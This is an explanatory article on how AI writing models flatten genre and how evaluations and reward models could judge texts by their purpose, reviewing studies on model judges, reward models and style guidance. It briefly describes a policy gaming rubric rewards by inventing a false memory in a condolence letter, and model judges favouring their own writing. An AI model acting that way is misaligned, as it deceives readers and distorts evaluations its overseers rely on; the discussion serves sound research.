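Using a model can make it harder for readers to tell what a writer thinks. In another experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among heavy users of the model than among people without access. The heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, although they were about as satisfied with them. But participants chose how much to use the model, so people with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

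Readers may also lose clues about the author. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict authors' traits, including age, gender, politics and personality, from their original texts. On rewritten texts, accuracy fell by about six percentage points on average. The score for age fell most, from 0.35 to 0.26, when random guessing would score 0.24. The classifiers' errors also leaned toward labeling authors as older, male and Democratic.

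The classifiers were trained only on original texts, so they may have missed other clues in the rewritten versions. Human readers might also notice different things. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that losing the original clues could sometimes help people by protecting them from surveillance or discrimination.

There is less evidence that readers lose track of a text's purpose. Removing "I" from an opinion piece takes away one sign that the writer is offering an opinion, but none of these studies tested whether readers then misunderstood what the text was for.

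Newcomers might also learn a genre's conventions badly if a model supplies them. Colando and colleagues worry that students who hand over their writing to a model won't learn to adapt it to different readers. The reports moved closer to expert writing, so the results don't suggest that the students are learning the wrong conventions. The danger is more that a student can submit a report with the right conventions without understanding why experts use them.

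Some readers, however, prefer the edited text. Miletić and Falk had 20 experts rate original passages and versions edited by GPT-3.5. Overall, the experts found the edited versions clearer and more exciting, though they also expressed negative views of language models. This was a small pilot study, but it suggests that a more uniform style can help people who have to read a lot of papers.

A common style might also help people who write in a second language. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that rewriting makes it harder for classifiers to identify an author's native language. This could lead reviewers who are prejudiced against foreign-sounding writing to judge the work more fairly, though the study doesn't test that. Classifiers also recognised more of the American English texts after rewriting, which suggests that the common style may be closer to American English than to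 a neutral standard.

People standardised genres long before language models. The statistics students had to follow a set order of sections, and their instructor gave them an example report. Scientific abstracts were becoming more uniform before ChatGPT. Such conventions save time because readers know where to look for information.

This is a good defence of uniformity within a genre, but not across genres. Customers can find the serial numbers in a product recall notice faster if all recall notices share a layout, but that is no reason to give condolence letters that layout too.

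## How can an evaluation take purpose into account?

The simplest way is to tell the judges what each text is for. Judges who know this agree slightly more often, and they sometimes prefer a different response. But a judge may still use the purpose badly. To test for this, researchers can keep the texts the same, change the purpose, and check whether the judge's choices change in the same way as those of people who use the genre.

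### Telling the judges who is asking

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort 3,580 requests from five standard test sets. About 76% were open-ended, 19% depended on opinions or values, and 18% lacked essential information, such as which league a question about the "best team" referred to. Three language models unanimously labeled 1,881 of the requests as needing more context.

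The researchers supplied this context as follow-up questions and answers. For a request to plan five days in Switzerland, one question was about the budget, with economy, mid-range and luxury as the possible answers. Each request had about nine questions on average. GPT-4o picked one answer to each question so that the answers together described a consistent user.

The experiment had three settings:

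| Setting | Does the writer see the context? | Does the judge see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | No |
| Judge only | No | Yes |
| Shared | Yes | Yes |

Three pairs of language models wrote responses. Three people judged the responses to each of 100 requests for every pair in every setting, for a total of 2,700 judgments. Five language models also acted as judges, and no model judged a pair it belonged to.

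Agreement, meaning how often a judgment matched the majority's choice, rose from 66–71% without context to 71–76% with it among people, and from 64–73% to 75–81% among model judges. All the increases among model judges were statistically significant, but only one of the six among people was.

These percentages overstate how much the judges agreed, because a majority always includes most of the judges. If three people chose at random and never declared a tie, their judgments would match the majority 75% of the time. If they declared ties as often as they chose each response, they would match it 63% of the time. So without context, people agreed about as often as they would have by guessing, and context only raised their agreement to the top of that 63–75% range. The models in each pair had similar leaderboard rankings, so many of the choices were probably hard. When one response met more of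 the user's stated needs than the other, judges agreed 77–83% of the time.

### Did the judges change their minds?

The context also reversed some rankings. The table shows the percentage of requests each model won, with the first-named model's share first. The rest were ties.

| Models compared | Judges | Standard | Judge only | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
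| | Models | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| | Models | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| | Models | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

The largest changes are in the shared setting, where GPT-4o overtakes Gemini with both kinds of judge. But in that setting the models writing the responses had the context too, so the responses were different. GPT-4o may be better at following nine extra instructions, which wouldn't mean that the standard evaluation was wrong about the original responses.

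The judge-only setting is a better test of the judges, because the writers still hadn't seen the context. Here people favoured the same model as before in all three pairs. The model judges reversed two rankings and turned a tie between Claude and Llama into a lead for Llama. Each human result is based on only 80 to 93 requests, so people's preferences may have shifted too, but by too little to detect.

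The instructions might explain some of the difference. Without context, the model judges only had to say which response was better. With context, they had to check each of the user's answers and choose the response that incorporated more of them, and their rate of ties fell from 6–8% to less than 1%. People also had to check each answer before choosing, but their ties became more common in two of the three pairs. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that people have no clear preference when both responses meet the user's needs well enough, while model judges magnify small differences.

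Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping the longer instructions but giving the judge a different user's context. If the verdicts changed just as much with the wrong context, the instructions would be responsible for the change.

The judges also explained their choices, and GPT-4o sorted their reasons into surface-level ones, such as clarity, formatting, tone and length, and content-level ones, such as relevance, correctness and fit with the context. Context reduced the share of surface-level reasons by 5–7 percentage points. The researchers consider this an improvement, but it isn't clearly one for genre. The note about Mill Lane suits the neighbours largely because of its tone. A judge who called the council's notice "too formal for neighbours" could be giving either kind of reason, so some of the drop may come from how GPT-4o labelled the reasons.

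### What default responses assume

A writer with no context has to guess who is asking. If the judge then rates the response for several possible users, the highest rating suggests which user the writer had in mind.

Malaviya and colleagues tried this with 12 user attributes, including expertise, culture and age. GPT-4o answered up to 1,000 requests for each attribute, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how relevant each answer would be to different users. The default answers suited people with a basic understanding of the topic better than experts. They also seemed to suit Western, better-off, and young or middle-aged users best. People also rated 25 answers for each of three attributes. Their ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture, but only 0.28 for income, so the evidence for income is weak.

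The same method could show which genre a model defaults to. Suppose judges rate its response to "write something about the road closure" 2 out of 5 for the council officer, 2 for the resident and 5 for the dispatcher. The model has probably defaulted to a plain summary. If the response scored 3 for all three, it may be a compromise that suits none of them especially well. Repeating this with many vague requests would show whether the model defaults to the same genre every time.

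A fixed default doesn't prove that a model's genres are flattened, because the model might change its style when the user states a purpose. The researchers also tested this by telling GPT-4o about each possible user in turn and having Gemini rate the new answers. GPT-4o served some users much better than others, especially when they differed in age, gender, or the length or detail they wanted.

### Other ways to judge fitness for purpose

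Other designs keep different things the same, so they miss different problems.

| Design | What stays the same | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria written for each request | The request | Whether the verdict would change with the purpose |
| Judges who use the genre | The community and its standards | The needs of readers outside it |
| Distance from human texts | The register | Whether a particular text does its job |
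| Tests of what readers can do | The reader's task | Effects such as comfort |

**Criteria for each request.** *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei et al., 2025) is a benchmark of 1,239 writing requests from 100 areas, including finance, law and advertising. For each request, a language model writes five criteria and describes what better and worse responses would look like. A judge scores the response from 1 to 10 on each criterion, and the final score is the average.

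To check this method, five trained annotators compared pairs of responses to 300 requests. The table shows how often two model judges, using three kinds of criteria, agreed with the annotators.

| Criteria | ChatGPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|
| One list for every request | 69% | 65% |
| One list for each domain, written by experts | 40% | 59% |
| Five criteria for each request, written by a model | 79% | 87% |

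The expert lists did worse than a single general list. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the variety of tasks within each domain, and a domain such as politics and law is much broader than a genre. But an agreement rate of 40% is close to what guessing would produce, so the lists may have been poor. The comparison also changes who wrote the criteria. If experts wrote criteria for individual requests, we could tell whether the specificity helped or the model was just better at writing criteria.

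The method has two weaknesses for judging genre. Each request has only one purpose, so a judge could agree with the annotators by recognising good writing in general. The average also weights all five criteria equally, so a condolence letter that scores 10 on four criteria and 1 on tact averages 8.2, higher than a letter that scores 8 on everything.

Judges who need a text for their own work are less likely to accept that trade-off. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on routine tasks at the research group Epoch AI, using the standards it applies to employees. The best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

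In one task, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from, but it made a chart too cluttered to communicate well. An Epoch designer made a simple one. A judge who didn't know the chart's purpose could easily have preferred the one with more information.

Members of a community can still reach different conclusions, depending on what they look for. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) cites two earlier comparisons of AI and human peer reviews. In one, human reviewers of 119 articles for a medical journal raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human ones on five of seven criteria, without knowing which were which. The comparisons used different measures, as well as different manuscripts and models. A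 long list of varied points may help an author revise, while an editor making a decision may prefer a shorter review that identifies the worst problem.

The distance that Nieth and colleagues measured between model and human texts in the same register doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But it compares collections of texts, so it can't show which of two notices is better. A notice with typical grammar could still have the wrong date. The feature counts are also stable only for texts of about 400 tokens or more, and many notices and condolence letters are shorter than that.

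A more direct test of the Mill Lane notice would be to give it to drivers and ask whether they could use the lane at 07:30 on 3 March. The correct answer is yes, because the closure starts at 08:00, but someone who had read only the neighbour's note would probably say no.

*DAYJOB* (2026), by Surge AI, a company that sells training data, gives an example of what such tests could catch. Anna wants to know whether selling her flat in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An AI agent correctly replies that she would meet the residence requirement for a large tax exemption on either date, but it doesn't mention that she will stop meeting it around the end of August 2027. A judge who checks only whether the reply answers the question would pass it. But if we asked Anna how long she could safely wait after a buyer pulled out, she couldn't tell us.

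No published study seems to use reader tests to compare model writing across genres. These tests would work well for instructions, notices and advice, but less well for eulogies, because a mourner doesn't have to do anything after hearing one, and asking whether it helped would again mean relying on opinions.

### A test that crosses purposes with texts

None of these four designs changes the purpose while keeping the texts the same. Zhou and Li did this in RMGAP, but language models wrote the purposes, and the length of the responses varied with their style. A stronger version could work like this:

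1. **Collect real purposes.** Ask people who have just used a chatbot to write something who it was for and what they wanted it to do. Describe their situation in the prompt, but not the style they need. "I have to give legal notice of the closure" is a purpose, while "be formal" already gives part of the answer.
2. **Get a text for each purpose.** Have the same writers produce all the texts in a set, and include both people and models among the writers. Add a decoy that has the usual features of the genre but fails its reader, such as a formal notice without dates.
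3. **Match the facts and the length.** The original Mill Lane note leaves out the hours, so a scorer could reject it for the officer without considering its style. Length and content are also part of fitness for purpose, so test the unmatched texts separately.
4. **Let users of the genre set the answers.** Council officers should rate every text as a legal notice, residents as a message to neighbours, and dispatchers as a source for planning routes.
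5. **Score every text under every purpose.** Repeat this with the purpose reworded and with no purpose at all.

Suppose that the readers rate the three texts out of 10, and a reward model scores them on the same scale. These results are invented:

| Purpose | Scored by | Notice | Note | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give legal notice | Readers | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| | Reward model | 6 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Warn the neighbours | Readers | 3 | 8 | 4 |
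| | Reward model | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Reroute the vans | Readers | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| | Reward model | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7 |

Averaged over the three purposes, both the readers and the reward model score the notice 5, the note 4 and the summary 6. An evaluation that reported only these averages would therefore show no error in the reward model. But the reward model would choose the summary for the resident, whose neighbours rate the summary half as highly as the note.

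To see the problem, we can split the score of text $t$ for purpose $p$ into four parts:

$$s_{pt} = m + a_p + b_t + c_{pt}$$

$m$ is the overall average, and $a_p$ is how generous the scorer is under purpose $p$, which can't affect the ranking. $b_t$ is how far the text's average quality is above or below the overall average. The remainder, $c_{pt}$, is how much better or worse the text does under this purpose than its average would predict. In the example, the readers' scores give each text a $c_{pt}$ of +4 for its own purpose and −2 for the others, while the reward model's scores give only +1 and −0.5.

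Reward models don't all use the same scale, so it is better to report a proportion:

$$\text{share due to fit} = \frac{\sum c_{pt}^2}{\sum b_t^2 + \sum c_{pt}^2}$$

with both sums taken over all nine scores. This is 92% for the readers and 43% for the reward model. If the scorer added the same bonus for each text whatever the purpose, it would be zero.

A scorer could get a high share even if its scores change with purpose in the wrong way, so the evaluation should also count how many of the readers' reversals it matches. Readers rank the notice above the note for the officer and below it for the resident, and so does the reward model. It also matches their reversal between the notice and the summary. But it ranks the summary above the note for both the resident and the dispatcher, where readers reverse the order, so it matches two of the three reversals.

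Some reversals will be noise. If the reward model often changes its ranking when the same purpose is reworded, its reversals between different purposes are weaker evidence that it responds to purpose. The evaluation should therefore report how often the ranking changes in each case. When the prompt gives no purpose, the gaps between the scores should shrink.

Readers will sometimes disagree, and leaving out those cases would make the test too easy. If 60% of residents prefer the note to the summary, a well-calibrated reward model should score the note about 0.41 points higher rather than maximize the gap.

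The test doesn't need to be very large. With 200 sets of three texts, the standard error of the share of reversals followed would be at most about 3.5 percentage points, even if all three reversals in a set tended to succeed or fail together. Recruiting enough officers, residents and dispatchers would probably be the hardest part.

### Invented users and typical texts

The purposes in existing tests may not be ones that real users have. When people checked the follow-up questions for 154 of the requests in *Contextualized Evaluations*, they considered about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic. But real users rarely provide nine facts about themselves, and *Contextualized Evaluations* didn't test how the number of facts affected the results.

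As in RMGAP, some of the facts are style instructions, such as a request for a bulleted list, which a judge can check off. If a resident wants a short, friendly message that mentions parking, "Greetings, valued neighbours! Parking is available" meets all three requirements, but few people would send it. This is another reason to describe the situation and let the scorer work out the style.

Using typical texts as a standard penalises good texts that break conventions, such as a eulogy that opens with a joke. The test should therefore include successful texts that break conventions, as well as decoys that follow them. Researchers should also recruit readers from more than one place or culture, since a condolence letter that seems warm in one family may seem intrusive in another.

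### Judges that prefer their own writing

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often use language models instead. But a model judge may favour its own writing. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce this bias and could make it worse.

The bias can affect real applicants. Feedbagel's *Study Finds AI Hiring Tools Favor AI-Generated Resumes Over Human-Written Ones* summarises an experiment in which models consistently preferred résumés they had written. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified rivals. This also complicates the idea of fitness for purpose, because a résumé that appeals to a model serves the applicant well when a model is the first reader, even if it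 leads the employer to choose the wrong person.

Models may favour these texts for reasons other than having written them. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) raises the possibility that the same preference for a certain style shapes both what a model writes and what it rewards. If so, stopping models from judging their own responses, as Malaviya and colleagues did, would solve only part of the problem, because a judge could still favour other models that write in the same style.

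In the crossed test, a fixed bonus for one style would raise $b_t$ and leave $c_{pt}$ unchanged, so the evaluation would still measure how much the scorer responds to purpose. But the bonus could change the rankings. One extra point for the summary would make the reward model in the example rank it first for all three purposes. The readers' ratings differ so much between purposes that the same bonus wouldn't change any of their first choices. Comparing texts by the same writer would cancel a bonus for that writer, but not a preference for the summary's neutral style.

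People who use a genre can help show whether a model judge is merely favouring its own kind of writing. King and Worthington found that AI peer reviews were better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. An AI judge preferred the AI reviews, which could have been bias. But Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that former journal editors also preferred them in most cases, without knowing which ones were AI-written.

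## Can reward models be trained to respect purpose?

Reward models can be trained to respect purpose, at least when the request states it. After training on pairs of examples in which a change of purpose reverses the right answer, one reward model chose correctly in 96% of new examples of the same kind, up from 75%. Guessing an unstated purpose is much harder. We also don't know how much such training would improve a policy's writing, because the main studies tested how reward models choose between texts and didn't train a policy on their scores.

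### Guess the purpose, then judge the text

Pitis and colleagues score responses in two steps, first working out the context of the request, including its purpose, and then judging the responses in that context. Their method puts the context into words, so people can check and correct it, whereas distributional preference learning represents hidden context as a range of scores.

The first section gave their inequality for a request with one true context. The general version covers a request that several kinds of people might send. Let $p(z \mid x)$ be the share of people sending request $x$ who have purpose $z$, and let $\hat p(z \mid x)$ be the reward model's guess at that share. Let $\Delta_z$ be the true lead of one response over another for purpose $z$, and $\hat\Delta_z$ the reward model's estimate. The error in the overall lead is then at most

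$$\sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\big|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z\big| \;+\; \sum_z \big|\hat\Delta_z\big|\,\big|p(z \mid x) - \hat p(z \mid x)\big|$$

The first sum is the error from judging badly for each purpose, and the second is the error from guessing the purposes badly.

In the earlier example, "write something about the road closure", suppose a quarter of the people who type the prompt are council officers and the rest are residents. The notice is 4 points better than the note for an officer and 4 points worse for a resident, so on average it is 2 points worse. The scores of a reward model that underweights purpose might reflect only half of each difference. If the model also weights the senders as three-quarters officers, it puts the notice 1 point ahead, which is an error of 3 points. The table compares this with some alternatives.

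| Reward model | Notice's lead | Error | Most the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees half of each difference, expects mostly officers | +1 | 3 | 4 |
| Sees half of each difference, expects the right mix | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Judges perfectly, expects mostly officers | +2 | 4 | 4 |
| Sees no difference for either purpose | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Correcting the reward model's guess about the purpose is enough to make it score the note higher. Correcting only its judgment makes the error larger, because the model then applies the wrong purpose more strongly, and it does worse than a reward model that can't tell the two texts apart. So the better a reward model gets at using a purpose, the more harm a wrong guess can do.

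Even with a perfect guess about the mix, the officers would get a note they can't use. The prompt therefore has to include who is asking, or the policy has to respond with a question to find out.

The method also leaves open how detailed the context should be. With no context, all the error comes from judging. At the other extreme, a context such as "the preferred response is the note" makes judging trivial but makes guessing the context as hard as writing the response. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes.

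### Training on reversed preferences

Pitis and colleagues used the paired examples mentioned in the first section, which were written by GPT-4 Turbo, to teach a reward model the second step. Each prompt comes with two responses and two contexts, and each context suits a different response. One prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. In one context, a student in a nutrition class needs verified facts about food and history. In the other, a student in a business competition needs the economic case.

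Each context is written both as a short criterion, such as a preference for nutritional facts, and as a scenario that describes the student's situation. There are 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. When people checked 100 samples of each form, they agreed with the intended answer 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

The researchers then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 34,000 examples from this dataset and a general one. The table's last column comes from another group's benchmark, in which system prompts supply the context.

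| Model | Criterion given | Scenario given | System prompt given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model after fine-tuning | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Same model before fine-tuning | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

Without the context, every model in the table scored between 49% and 52%, as expected from the design. We can therefore use the formula from the discussion of RMGAP to see how often a model adapts. Before fine-tuning, the share of scenario pairs in which the reward model followed the context was about 50 percentage points higher than the share in which it reversed the wrong way. Afterward, the difference was 92 points.

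The first two columns make the fine-tuned model look better than it is, because it had trained on thousands of similar examples and the other models had not. Its 11-point gain on the other group's benchmark is better evidence that it learned something general, though it still chose wrongly there about one time in five.

The dataset was also meant to be easy once the context is known, and some of its pairs don't test genre. In the pizza example, one response is about vitamin C and the other is about sales, so a scorer can match words in the context to words in the response. That shortcut wouldn't work for the three Mill Lane texts, because they share a subject. However, some criteria concern style, including one that requires a formal, professional tone.

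In a further test, the researchers tried to reverse the usual preference by telling the models to look for bad examples and rate poor responses higher. On public votes from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LM Arena), the fine-tuned model still chose the response that people had preferred 51.8% of the time. A model that followed the instruction would choose it far less than half the time. Llama 3 70B Instruct chose it 35.2% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 39.3%, so the larger models were better at following this unusual instruction.

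This kind of training needs few human annotators, because a language model writes the examples. But the reward model then learns the language model's idea of what suits each situation. The examples are mostly in English, cover only single requests, and don't come from people who needed the texts.

### When nobody states the purpose

Most of the Chatbot Arena requests come without context. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 guess a context for each of 1,000 conversations, based on the prompt and the two responses. This raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 could also see which response the person had preferred, the context it wrote raised accuracy to 90.9%.

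The 90.9% is closer to an upper limit than to a realistic target, because GPT-4 wrote the contexts knowing which response was preferred and could tailor them to it. If someone preferred the shorter response, GPT-4 could write that the user likes brief answers, whether or not that was the reason. A good guess at the purpose, made without seeing the answer, may therefore add less than 13 points.

A user's earlier choices are a more practical source of information. The researchers created five user profiles, had GPT-4 Turbo choose responses as each user would, and then inferred a profile from some of those choices. On average, the fine-tuned model's preferences matched the user's other choices 52.8% of the time without a profile, 63.7% with one inferred from two choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the true profile. For one user whose tastes differed sharply from the model's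 defaults, the match rate rose from 31.3% without a profile to 76.4% with one inferred from 32 choices.

The invented users had the same tastes on every occasion, but a person's purpose changes from one request to the next, so learning what someone wants may be harder than these results suggest. The resident who sends a friendly note about Mill Lane may write to the council the next day to claim for a damaged car. A profile that says the resident likes a chatty style would suit the note but not the claim. Flattening could then happen within one person's writing, as every text drifts toward that person's usual style.

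### Reward models for a single genre

A developer could avoid guessing by training a separate reward model for each genre. Fiction has received the most attention, partly because websites host many stories that readers have voted on.

For *LitBench* (2026), Fein, Russo and colleagues paired stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt and treated the one with more upvotes as better. They used 43,827 pairs from before 2023 for training and 2,480 later pairs for testing. Their best reward models, one scalar and one generative, agreed with the votes 78% of the time. The best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed 73% of the time, and small open models used as judges mostly scored between 58% and 66%.

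Votes depend on more than quality, so the researchers spent much of their effort cleaning the data. An older story has had more time to collect votes, so they kept a pair only if the more popular story was also the newer one. They also balanced the pairs by length, because the winner had been longer 65% of the time. Much larger datasets without these precautions gave worse results. With 395,000 pairs that ignored the posting date, a small reward model's accuracy levelled off at 65%. With 1.03 million pairs that weren't balanced by length, it levelled off at 70%, and the model usually just gave the longer story the higher score.

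*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test, in which a scorer has to pick the best of four stories, so guessing would get 25%. GPT-4o, the best general model, got 66.3%, while most of the scalar reward models got less than a third right. The paper's own reward model, StoryReward, got 75.0% when built on Qwen3 8B. The version built on Llama 3.1 8B got only 61.4%, less than GPT-4o, so the training data can't explain all of the success.

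Most of StoryReward's roughly 100,000 training pairs involved stories by language models. In an earlier attempt, the researchers always paired a human story with a model's story and marked the human one as better. The resulting reward model scored below 30%, probably because it had learned to recognise human prose instead of judging the story. They got better results by comparing two model-written continuations, one of them by a model that had been shown how the human author continued the story.

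A reward model may learn a narrow taste from some of the remaining pairs. To make worse versions of human stories, the researchers had a model rewrite them, and one of the prompts called for more poetic and rhythmical prose. The rewrites may well have been worse, but a reward model trained on them could learn to score poetic prose lower even when a reader asks for it.

### Do these reward models improve the writing?

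Neither group trained a policy on its reward model, but both used the scores to choose among finished stories. Xia and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and people ranked the stories. The Qwen version of StoryReward picked a higher-ranked story than each of five general reward models in 68–75% of cases, and a lower-ranked one in 14–26%. This comparison didn't include GPT-4o, which had been the strongest general judge.

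Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. They asked people to choose between the stories that their scalar reward model had scored highest and lowest. People chose the highest-scored story 56.4% of the time. This is a small advantage for the best of 64 over the worst, and much less than the model's 78% accuracy on Reddit stories would lead us to expect. One likely reason is that stories by the same two models differ less than stories by different people.

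That is a problem because, during training, a reward model has to compare many responses from one policy. StoryReward has a similar weakness. Human stories are the right answer in about 45% of its benchmark, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that StoryReward lags when all four stories come from models.

Training could also exaggerate habits that do little harm when a reward model only picks from a list. StoryReward tended to choose stories with more very short and very long sentences than the stories people chose. Its choices scored 11.8% higher on the researchers' measure of this, and the gap was slightly larger when it chose wrongly. A policy trained hard on this reward might overuse three-word sentences.

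### What a specialist can't do

Training a reward model on one genre doesn't help it much on others. On five writing benchmarks made up largely of model-written text, the best LitBench reward model scored 47–54% on four and 67% on the fifth. The paragraph scorer by Chakrabarty and colleagues did equally badly on stories, scoring 24.0% on the four-story test, which is about chance. However, it was built for paragraphs, and the stories average about 3,000 words.

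Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories and noticed that the winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. A reward model that has learned to score twists highly shouldn't be used on product recall notices. A developer with a separate reward model for each genre therefore needs a way to choose between them, which again means guessing the purpose. Even stories serve several purposes, and a parent who wants a bedtime story may not want the kind of ending that wins votes on Reddit.

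Specialist reward models also need a great deal of data. Computing is the smaller expense. LitBench took about 500 GPU hours in total, including failed runs, while Xia and colleagues spent about $10,000 on annotation and annotation software, mostly to build a benchmark of 1,133 items. The larger obstacle is that few genres have a public audience that votes. People don't upvote condolence letters, and even when a recall notice turns out to work, nobody has compared it with an alternative.

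Reversed preferences can produce many comparisons from a few texts. Suppose a developer has one good text about the same event in each of ten genres. Each text is the right answer for its own purpose and a wrong answer for the other nine, so ten texts give 90 comparisons. These would teach a reward model to tell a recall notice from a press release, but teaching it to tell a good recall notice from a mediocre one still takes several texts for the same purpose and people who can judge them.

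### Criteria written for each request

A reward can also come from a list of criteria that a language model writes for each request. A judge scores every response against the list, and the weighted total becomes the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, s_i(x, y)$$

Here $s_i(x, y)$ is the score of response $y$ on the $i$-th criterion for request $x$, and $w_i(x)$ is the weight of that criterion. Both the criteria and their weights can change with the request. Headings can therefore count in favour of a lab report and against a condolence letter.

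When used only to evaluate writing, as in WritingBench, such criteria match human choices better than a single list for every request. Pitis and colleagues' fine-tuned reward model was almost always right when it had a clear criterion, which is also encouraging for the judging step. But those examples supplied the correct criterion. In training, a language model would have to write the criterion, and a wrong guess about the purpose would affect the score of every response to that request.

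Some work uses written feedback as a reward. Xia and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Jia and colleagues in which one agent writes a text, another reviews it in detail, and the review guides further training. This reduces the need for human examples. But the method won't necessarily make a model better at fitting different genres, because a reviewer can give detailed feedback while applying the same taste to every genre.

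Spelling out reasons can even make a judge worse. The generative reward model in LitBench agreed with readers' votes up to 78% of the time when it gave its verdict directly, but only 72% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Fein and colleagues suggest that reasoning adds noise to judgments of whether a story is good. A list of criteria is more structured than free reasoning, so it may not have the same effect, but a more explicit judge isn't necessarily more accurate.

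The clearest danger is that a policy learns to satisfy the criteria without serving the reader. Suppose the criteria for a condolence letter are to name the dead man, share a specific memory, offer practical help and avoid clichés. A policy could get full marks by inventing a fishing trip and offering to do the shopping, even if the sender lives abroad and never met him. The judge can't tell that the memory is false. A criterion that penalizes facts not given in the request would catch this, but someone has to think of it first, and the policy may then learn to exploit another gap in the criteria.

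The method also takes more computation to run. If a policy writes 16 responses to a request and a judge scores each on five criteria separately, every request needs 80 judgments as well as the list of criteria. A scalar reward model needs only 16 quick scores. But a developer can read the list and see what purpose it assumes. This could be an advantage for rare genres such as recall notices, because a specialist could correct a list much faster than anyone could collect thousands of comparisons.

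### Rewarding the human range of styles

Another proposal, from Nieth and colleagues, is to train models to match how people write in each register by reducing the distance they measured between model and human texts. They present this as future work, and nobody seems to have published a test of it yet.

A developer would first have to turn this distance between collections into a reward for a single text. One way follows from the formula for the distance. A text $y$ brings the two collections closer together if it has a high value of

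$$\text{reward}(y) = \bar{k}(y, H) - \bar{k}(y, M)$$

where $\bar{k}(y, H)$ is its average similarity to human texts in the register and $\bar{k}(y, M)$ is its average similarity to the model's other texts.

Suppose that people write half of their condolence letters in a brief style and half in a fuller one, while a model writes 90% in the brief style. Suppose also that two letters have a similarity of 1 if they share a style and 0 otherwise, and that the reward is a letter's average similarity to human letters minus its average similarity to the model's letters. A brief letter then earns 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, and a fuller letter earns 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4. Training would make fuller letters more common until the model reached the human mix, when both rewards would be zero. If the reward counted only similarity to human letters, both styles would earn 0.5 and training would not favor either.

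A reward for matching the human range of styles in every register would work directly against both flattening and the loss of variety within a genre. A model that matched that range in each register would also match the differences between registers. The reward also needs no raters, so it would avoid whatever general preferences they have.

But the human mix isn't always the right target. Whether a brief or a fuller letter is better depends on how well the writer knew the person who died, and the reward doesn't measure whether the model uses each style for the right reader. A policy could match the human mix exactly by choosing styles at random. Nieth and colleagues warn that the texts closest to human writing may not be fluent or accurate, or tell a convincing story. Developers would need to combine the distance with a reward for quality and decide how much each should count.

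Rigid imitation is also a risk. A good text with unusual grammar for its register may lose points unless enough texts in the human collection share that grammar. Including enough of them requires a large collection. Nieth and colleagues used 600 texts for each register, because smaller samples gave less stable distances, and they used only writing from before ChatGPT's release. A developer could easily find that many news reports but might struggle to find 600 eulogies, let alone 600 good ones.

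Nieth and colleagues also propose a safer use for the distance. Before training, a developer could use it to check whether the example answers follow the human range of styles. During training, the developer could use it to detect when a policy starts to leave that range, without making it a score that training could teach the policy to exploit.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers also decide what to reward when they write down how a model should behave. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public document that it trains its models to respect. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, an earlier version had a section called "Be approachable", which described a warm and empathetic default style and how the model could adapt it. Another section, "Use appropriate style", gave defaults for formatting and delivery that were meant to make responses clear and usable.

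Defaults like these don't have to be purpose-blind, since a user can override them. They matter most for requests that leave the style open, such as "write something about the road closure". If raters or judges used the same defaults to score every kind of text, a warm tone and neat bullet points could raise a text's score regardless of its purpose.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that in October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI also removed most of the detailed style guidance. Citing the published list of changes, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that style should now depend more on users' preferences.

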